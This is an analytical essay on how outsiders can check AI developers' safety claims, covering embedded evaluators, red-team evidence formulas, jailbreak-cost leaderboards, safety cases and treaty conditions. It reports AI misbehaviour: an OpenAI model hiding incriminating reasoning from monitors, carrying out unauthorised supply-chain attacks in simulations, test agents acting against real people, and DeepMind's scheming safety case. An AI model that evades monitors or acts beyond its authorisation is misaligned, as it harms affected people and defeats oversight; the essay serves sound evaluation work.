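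Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with the consultancy Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for this work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. An evaluator with other business to protect may be less willing to publish bad news, so a careless developer would have less to fear from it.

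OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's September pledge to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and didn't mention that pledge. If Mowshowitz is right, the accord's vaguer promise was easier to meet.

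The terms for Apollo, one of the four, would still make it hard for OpenAI to hide a bad result. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Readers who know that something is missing can be suspicious, so OpenAI has more to lose by keeping information secret.

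Evaluators may also hold back without being told to, because a developer can end the relationship. METR and Redwood stood by the findings of their investigation into the Hugging Face attack and said that, apart from redactions of nonpublic information, OpenAI's feedback had removed nothing important to their conclusions. But they acknowledged that fear of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after future incidents had influenced how they wrote and edited the report.

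The companies may also have had other motives for making the offers. Both were under investigation and had reputations to repair before selling shares to the public. Voluntary evaluation might also persuade legislators that they needn't require it. The signal still has some value whatever the motive, because it depends on what a careless developer would lose by sending it. But these motives make it more important to find out how large that loss would be.

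### When deception becomes more profitable

The cost condition is harder to meet if a careless developer gains more from trust than a careful one does. Patell and Guest identify this problem among states. A state that intends to use powerful AI against its rivals gains more from avoiding an early war than a peaceful state does, so it will accept costs at least as high to look peaceful. They conclude that "sunk costs", which a state incurs whatever it does later, are a poor way to show restraint.

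The same could happen with companies. Trust might be worth 10 units to a careful developer but 20 to a careless one, which can use it to avoid inspections that would slow it down. The careless developer would then give up 14 units to be trusted. Patell and Guest also describe a "power shift" problem, in which a sacrifice that seems large today becomes trivial compared with what powerful AI would later bring. A pause or audit that distinguished careful developers from careless ones in 2026 might stop doing so as models become more valuable.

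Companies are easier to hold to their promises than the state in this model, because that state might become too powerful for anyone to punish. A developer still needs customers and has to obey courts. But its rivals and regulators can't assume that the penalties that matter to it now will always be large enough to make it keep its promises.

Patell and Guest think "reducible costs" are among the more promising signals. A state would place assets in escrow with a third party and recover them only if it kept its promise. An AI developer could similarly deposit 60 units and lose them if it committed a serious breach. Suppose the chance of such a breach is 10% for a careful developer and 40% for a careless one, so that their expected losses are 6 and 24 units. The careless developer would then not make the deposit even if being trusted were worth 20 units to it. Patell and Guest warn that such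 arrangements have few precedents and that the deposit may have to be enormous. For AI developers, the deposit would also create a further incentive to keep breaches secret if they lost it only when a breach became known.

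## What would show that AI safeguards work?

If a developer loses a deposit only after a known breach, outsiders still have to wait for something to go wrong. Testers can attack a safeguard before anyone is harmed. How much they learn depends on how differently sound and unsound safeguards would perform under attack.

### Tests that a bad safeguard would fail

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives a formula for how much people learn when testers try and fail to make an AI system cause harm. Its only author, Bandana Kaur, works at the research laboratory of APIsec, a security vendor that may gain if developers buy more testing, but anyone can check the formula.

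Let q₁ be the chance that a testing procedure produces the harm if the system is unsafe, and q₀ the chance if it is safe. If the procedure fails to produce the harm, the likelihood ratio in favour of safety is (1 − q₀)/(1 − q₁). Kaur expresses this in bits, using a logarithm to base 2:

bits = log₂[(1 − q₀)/(1 − q₁)].

One bit of evidence doubles the odds that a system is safe, and two bits quadruple them. Suppose a team of skilled testers would succeed against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. If the team fails, that result is 0.9/0.1 = 9 times as likely for a safe system as for an unsafe one, which amounts to 3.17 bits of evidence. Someone who was 50% confident that the system was safe before the test should then be 90% confident.

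A benchmark (a fixed list of test prompts) provides evidence much more slowly when the harm is rare. Suppose an unsafe model produces the harm once in 1,000 prompts and a safe one once in 2,000. Each harmless answer then provides about 0.0007 bits of evidence that the model is safe, so a developer would need roughly 4,400 of them to match the evidence from the skilled team's single failure. Even if a safe model never produced the harm, the developer would still need about 2,200.

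| Test in which nothing goes wrong | Chance of harm if unsafe | Chance of harm if safe | Bits | Belief that the system is safe, from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attack by a team that mostly defeats unsafe systems | 90% | 10% | 3.17 | 90% |
| One attack by a team that defeats nearly every system | 90% | 85% | 0.58 | 60% |
| 520 prompts, common harm | 1% per prompt | 0.5% per prompt | 3.78 | 93% |
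| 520 prompts, rare harm | 0.1% per prompt | 0.05% per prompt | 0.38 | 56% |

Kaur chose these rates as illustrations and did not measure them. The second team is as good as the first at breaking unsafe systems, but it also breaks most safe ones, so its failure to break a system is only weak evidence that the system is safe. A high success rate against unsafe systems is therefore not enough to make a test useful.

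AdvBench, a widely used benchmark, has 520 prompts, which is enough to test for a common harm. At the rates in the third row, an unsafe model would give about five bad answers and a safe one between two and three, so a result of only one bad answer would still favour the hypothesis that the model is safe. For a harm that occurs once in 100,000 prompts, 520 harmless answers provide only 0.004 bits of evidence.

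How much evidence a regulator should demand depends on how bad a mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, a regulator who begins undecided needs a likelihood ratio of 100. Three failed attacks by the first team would be more than enough. A benchmark would need about 9,200 harmless answers for a harm rate of one in 1,000, and about 92,000 for a rate of one in 10,000.

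These figures are easy to inflate. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, adapting each to the last reply, has made only one attack, because the prompts are not independent. A second attack has to start from scratch, preferably with a different tester. Testers also have to know q₁, which requires a positive control, meaning a trial of the procedure on a model known to be unsafe. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their testers succeed against them. If a model recognises tests, q₁ would be lower in practice than the control suggests.

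In July 2026, the nonprofit FAR.AI tried the same search for weaknesses on four leading models. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), finding a general way past the safeguards cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and about $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The search never succeeded against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which put the cost for those models above $14,200. The two successes served as something close to a positive control, because without them nobody could have told whether the models were strong or the search was weak. But FAR.AI used only attacks that were already public, so its result is not evidence about attackers who can invent new ones.

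### With the safeguard on and off

Testers can find out how much harm a safeguard prevents by comparing what happens with it on and with it off. The comparison shows them what would have happened without the safeguard, which nobody can observe in ordinary use.

On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that two OpenAI models with their safeguards off had broken into a simulated company network (The Jakarta Post, *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, 2026). The institute had spent five months building the network, and GPT-6.2 Astra broke through it in just over five hours. AISI called the result "a floor, not a ceiling", because success proves that a model has an ability, but failure may only mean that testers didn't get the best out of it.

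The simulated network had no human defenders, so the test doesn't show that the model could do the same to a well-guarded company. It also doesn't show whether OpenAI's safeguards would have stopped the attack. To find out, someone would have to repeat the test with the safeguards on. If a model completed 80 of 100 attacks without safeguards and 8 of 100 with them, the safeguards would have blocked 90% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. If it completed only 2 without them and none with them, testers would learn that the model was weak, but they would learn almost nothing about the safeguards.

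Only a developer, or someone it trusts, can switch off the safeguards of a model that runs on the developer's own computers. OpenAI has given AISI versions of its models with some guardrails removed, and has disabled selected protections so that the institute could test the others separately. Such tests can show whether layers of protection fail on the same attacks. Suppose a model's training alone stops 90% of attacks and a filter alone also stops 90%. If the layers fail independently, 1% of attacks should get past both. If testers find that 8% do, the two layers mostly miss the same attacks.

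Developers can also compare a new model with an old one on the same work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in which monitors flagged serious misbehaviour about half as often with Astra as with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Both models received the same tasks, so a difference in exposure can't explain the result, but a difference in detection might. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, which the monitors read. If the monitors caught 80% of Sol's misbehaviour but only 40% of Astra's, they would flag Astra half as often even if both models misbehaved equally often.

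OpenAI's other tests also showed improvement, so poorer detection is probably not the whole explanation. Later that month, however, AISI reported that in its simulations Astra carried out unauthorised software supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. Both findings can be correct, since a model may behave better on most tasks and worse in one kind of situation. Six days after Astra's release, OpenAI had added a warning to the system card that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

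A safeguard that works on the day of the comparison can still fail later. In October 2026 AISI tested removing dangerous material from the training data of protein-design models that anyone can download. It found that this worked but might not last if someone trains the model further.

### How long a safeguard holds

AISI has found a way past the safeguards of every system it has tested, but the time its experts needed varies greatly. Measuring that time therefore reveals differences that a pass or fail mark would hide. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. Experts needed 10 minutes to get past the first system's safeguards against biological misuse and more than seven hours to get past the second's, about 40 times as long.

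In 2026 the same team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. The earlier seven-hour result concerned a different danger, so the shorter time doesn't show that safeguards had weakened.

Seven hours of expert work is an obstacle for an amateur, who AISI expects would need far longer, but a minor one for a government or a well-funded criminal group. The work may also only need to be done once, because if the first person to succeed publishes the method, everyone else can use it until the developer notices and fixes the flaw. The 10-minute result came from a weakness that was already public. A developer that reports how long its safeguards held should therefore also report how quickly it finds and fixes such flaws.

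AISI notes that its figures measure whether people can get forbidden answers, which isn't the same as causing harm, since an answer may be wrong or too difficult for a novice to use. It also found that protection was very uneven. Biology was much better defended than most other subjects, and simple, widely known attacks still worked on some recent systems. More capable models weren't reliably harder to break, and capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in how well models resisted attack. A good result for one product and one danger therefore doesn't reliably predict the results for others.

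### Arguments that put the evidence together

Someone still has to judge what these results show together. In aviation and nuclear power, engineers do this with a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual parts of a safety case. The claim might be that a model cannot perform some harmful task, the evidence might be the model's test results, and the argument explains why those results support the claim.

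A clean record can be part of the evidence in a safety case, but the developer has to explain what it proves, so that readers can look for the weakest step in the argument. Lee and colleagues warn that the method was developed for systems that engineers design to a specification and that stay the same until somebody changes them. Developers discover many of an AI model's abilities only after training it. If a company builds a product on another firm's model, that model may also change without notice, which can make the company's safety case out of date.

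In a published safety case, Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims that its developer did not intend. DeepMind reasoned that a scheming model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and an awareness of its own situation to cause such harm. Tests indicated that Gemini did not have both.

Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months on this argument. Their paper, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), praises the argument's clarity and the decision to publish it, but reports serious gaps. The argument didn't define severe harm. It also didn't make clear whether "the model" included the tools and memory attached to it, or which Google employees would use the model and for what. It didn't say what would make it expire, even though developers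 want their models to become more aware of their situation because that makes them more useful.

The reviewers' main objection was to the claim that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. DeepMind had based this claim partly on the history of human employees. Ordinary oversight had stopped all but the most skilled from sabotaging or taking over a company, so DeepMind reasoned that it should also stop an AI of ordinary stealth. This is also an argument from a clean record, and the reviewers found no worked examples or data to support it. They offered two counterexamples in which nobody had to hide anything to cause severe harm. In 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers, and in 2012, a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes.

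The CrowdStrike case is a strong counterexample, with estimated losses of at least $2 billion in Britain alone. Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Both events were accidents, and a saboteur might find it harder to get a harmful change approved than an honest engineer who makes a mistake. But DeepMind needed to show that severe harm was impossible without great stealth, and one counterexample is enough to cast doubt on that.

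Better tests could not fix this weakness. If a reader is 95% confident in the tests but only 70% confident that severe harm requires both abilities, the argument supports about 67% confidence in its conclusion (0.95 × 0.7). Perfect tests would raise this only to 70%. The model might still be safe for reasons the argument doesn't cover.

The reviewers saw only what DeepMind had published, apart from a brief exchange with the company at the start and comments on a draft at the end. They couldn't tell if DeepMind had used the safety case to decide whether to release Gemini. Some of the gaps may therefore be in what the company published rather than in its work.

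### The demand for numbers

*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes a broader objection. MIRI has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone. The paper reviewed the frontier safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI in force in early 2025. None contained a process for estimating the total risk remaining after all safeguards are in place, and none properly allowed for the chance that tests would miss a dangerous ability. Several treated a model's measured performance as the most it could do, although tests show only the minimum it can do.

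Collman and colleagues also criticized the policies for covering only the dangers the companies had thought of. Anthropic's policy, for example, required a compelling case that it had left out no substantial threat, but excluded highly persuasive AI because nobody yet understood it well enough. They argued that mature industries assume they have missed some dangers, and that a company should estimate numerically even the risk from what it doesn't know.

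Companies have since replaced some of these policies, so the details may no longer apply. Collman and colleagues accept the objection that any such number would be a guess, but they want it anyway so that others can criticise it. NASA's history supports both points. Its managers' estimate of the shuttle's risk was badly wrong, but if they had only called the shuttle "safe enough", Feynman would have had no figure to challenge.

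### What different outsiders can check

Rishi Sunak, who created AISI as prime minister, told the New York Times that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework". How well outsiders can check a company's safety work depends on what they are allowed to see. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case could find flaws in its reasoning, but they couldn't check its facts. AISI can measure how well safeguards work because developers give it special versions of their models. Neither the reviewers nor AISI can tell from what they were given whether a company monitors its models during training, when many of the incidents of 2026 began.

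Embedded evaluators, like the METR team at Anthropic, could find out whether safeguards work. They could compare the written policy with what staff actually do, and ask to see the alerts that nobody followed up. An investigation after an incident, such as METR and Redwood's after the Hugging Face attack, can explain how the safeguards failed. But it covers a case chosen because something went wrong, so it can't show how often they succeed.

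This access has so far depended largely on developers' consent. If a law required audits, a careless developer couldn't avoid them by refusing access. But an auditor who checks only whether a company followed its own policy may give it a clean report even if the policy is bad.

Outside testing can be dangerous too, so every new tester with access to a dangerous model also needs safeguards. AISI disclosed in 2026 that AI agents in one of its routine cybersecurity tests had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

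### Predictions that a record could contradict

A developer could make even its own incident record informative by publishing in advance how many incidents it expects with and without the safeguard, the exposure those figures assume, and the share of incidents its monitoring should catch.

Suppose a developer predicts ten incidents of a certain kind in the coming year without its safeguard and one with it, and expects half of any incidents to become public. If incidents arrive as a Poisson process, the likelihood ratio for a working safeguard against a useless one, after k public incidents, is

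e^(0.5 × (10 − 1)) × (1/10)^k.

The ratio is about 90 with no public incidents, 9 with one, and 0.9 with two. Everyone therefore knows beforehand that none or one would count in the developer's favour and that three would count heavily against it, so the developer can't decide afterwards that three incidents show how well its monitoring works.

Kaur makes a similar proposal for tests, asking developers to register the harm, the rate they want to detect and their decision criteria before they see the results. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) describe how ordinary risk management also starts with a planning stage, in which an organisation decides how it will measure success and how much risk it will accept. They add that emerging practice in frontier AI often departs from established risk management, and that the technology has changed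 too fast for a stable scientific consensus to form.

The weak point is the prediction of how many incidents would happen without the safeguard. If the true figure is one a year rather than ten, and the safeguard would cut it to 0.1, a year without public incidents has a likelihood ratio of only 1.6. A developer that exaggerates the threat can make the same year look like strong evidence that the safeguard works. Outsiders need a way to check the prediction, but they have one only for some kinds of harm.

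Monitoring coverage is also easy to misread, because it measures how much activity the monitors watch, not how much misbehaviour they recognise. OpenAI monitors all external use of Astra in which the model has access to tools, but its monitors could still miss, for example, 40% of serious cases.

### Two claims tested

A developer might make the following predictions about criminals who take over its users' accounts, and about an attack with mass casualties. The numbers are invented.

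| What the developer publishes | Account fraud | Mass-casualty attack |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 10 million accounts | All use of its models |
| Expected without the safeguard | 1,000 takeovers a month | One attack in 50 years |
| Expected with the safeguard | 100 takeovers a month | One attack in 500 years |
| Expected detection | 80% of takeovers | Every attack |
| How outsiders can check the threat | Leave some accounts without the safeguard | No direct way |

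For fraud, the company can leave the new safeguard off for a randomly chosen 1% of accounts and refund anyone who loses money. If the safeguard works as expected, the company should detect about eight takeovers a month among those 100,000 accounts and about 79 among the other 9.9 million. If the safeguard were useless, the company would detect about 792 in the larger group. If criminals had lost interest, takeovers would fall in both groups. To check the 80% detection rate, testers can stage takeovers of dummy accounts and count how many the company notices. Chance hardly matters with numbers this large, so within a few months the company could rule out all the rival explanations for why it has recorded so few incidents.

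No developer could test a safeguard against planning massacres by turning it off for 1% of users. A year without an attack would also be very weak evidence, because it would be only 1.02 times as likely if the safeguard worked as if it were useless. A developer that wants to offer evidence has to make predictions about the steps that come before an attack. Testers can repeat those steps as often as they like.

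A developer could predict, for example, that its monitors will flag 95% of the disguised dangerous requests that independent testers send, while a critic might expect them to flag only 50%. Flagging all of the first ten requests would be about 600 times as likely at the developer's rate as at the critic's. Missing exactly three of the ten would be about 11 times as likely at the critic's rate. The results of ten requests can therefore do far more to settle this disagreement than a century without an attack.

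The testers' requests have to resemble those of real attackers, and nobody can be sure that they do. The result also doesn't show how many people want to attack, or whether an answer would help them, which takes laboratory trials to study. The company could justifiably claim that its monitors catch most requests of a certain kind, but not yet that its safeguards had prevented an attack or made one ten times less likely.

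### Quiet as a reason to relax limits

Governments may one day have to decide whether a period without incidents justifies loosening restrictions on AI. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a treaty that caps the computing power developers may use to train a model, and asks under what conditions the cap should rise. One possible condition is that the AI systems already in use have caused no harm.

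Finke calls this "weak evidence" that relaxing the cap is appropriate. Anyone who wanted to keep the cap could also cause an incident on purpose. His most important objection is that a quiet period under the restrictions may not show that development would be safe without them, because the models in use would be those the treaty allowed, and the treaty was meant to prevent danger from more powerful ones.

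Finke rates the condition as medium for accuracy and high for verifiability, meaning that signatories could easily tell whether it had been met. The verifiability rating looks too high, because in 2026 the typical incident took months to become public. A government or company that wanted the cap lifted could also conceal incidents until the decision was made. Finke recognises the general problem, since he expects companies with money at stake to work hard to satisfy any condition, whatever its purpose.

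He rates progress in preparedness, such as better safety research and defences, as high for accuracy but only medium for verifiability. He recommends a five-year treaty, during which a new organisation would propose the conditions for relaxing it. The conditions would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. If the parties couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it.

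One possible condition is that a powerful model withstands well-paid testers for a fixed time. Finke describes a system that testers attacked for a total of 3,000 hours, and none of them got harmful answers to all ten test requests. When its developers opened the challenge to the public, several people got harmful answers to all ten within five days.
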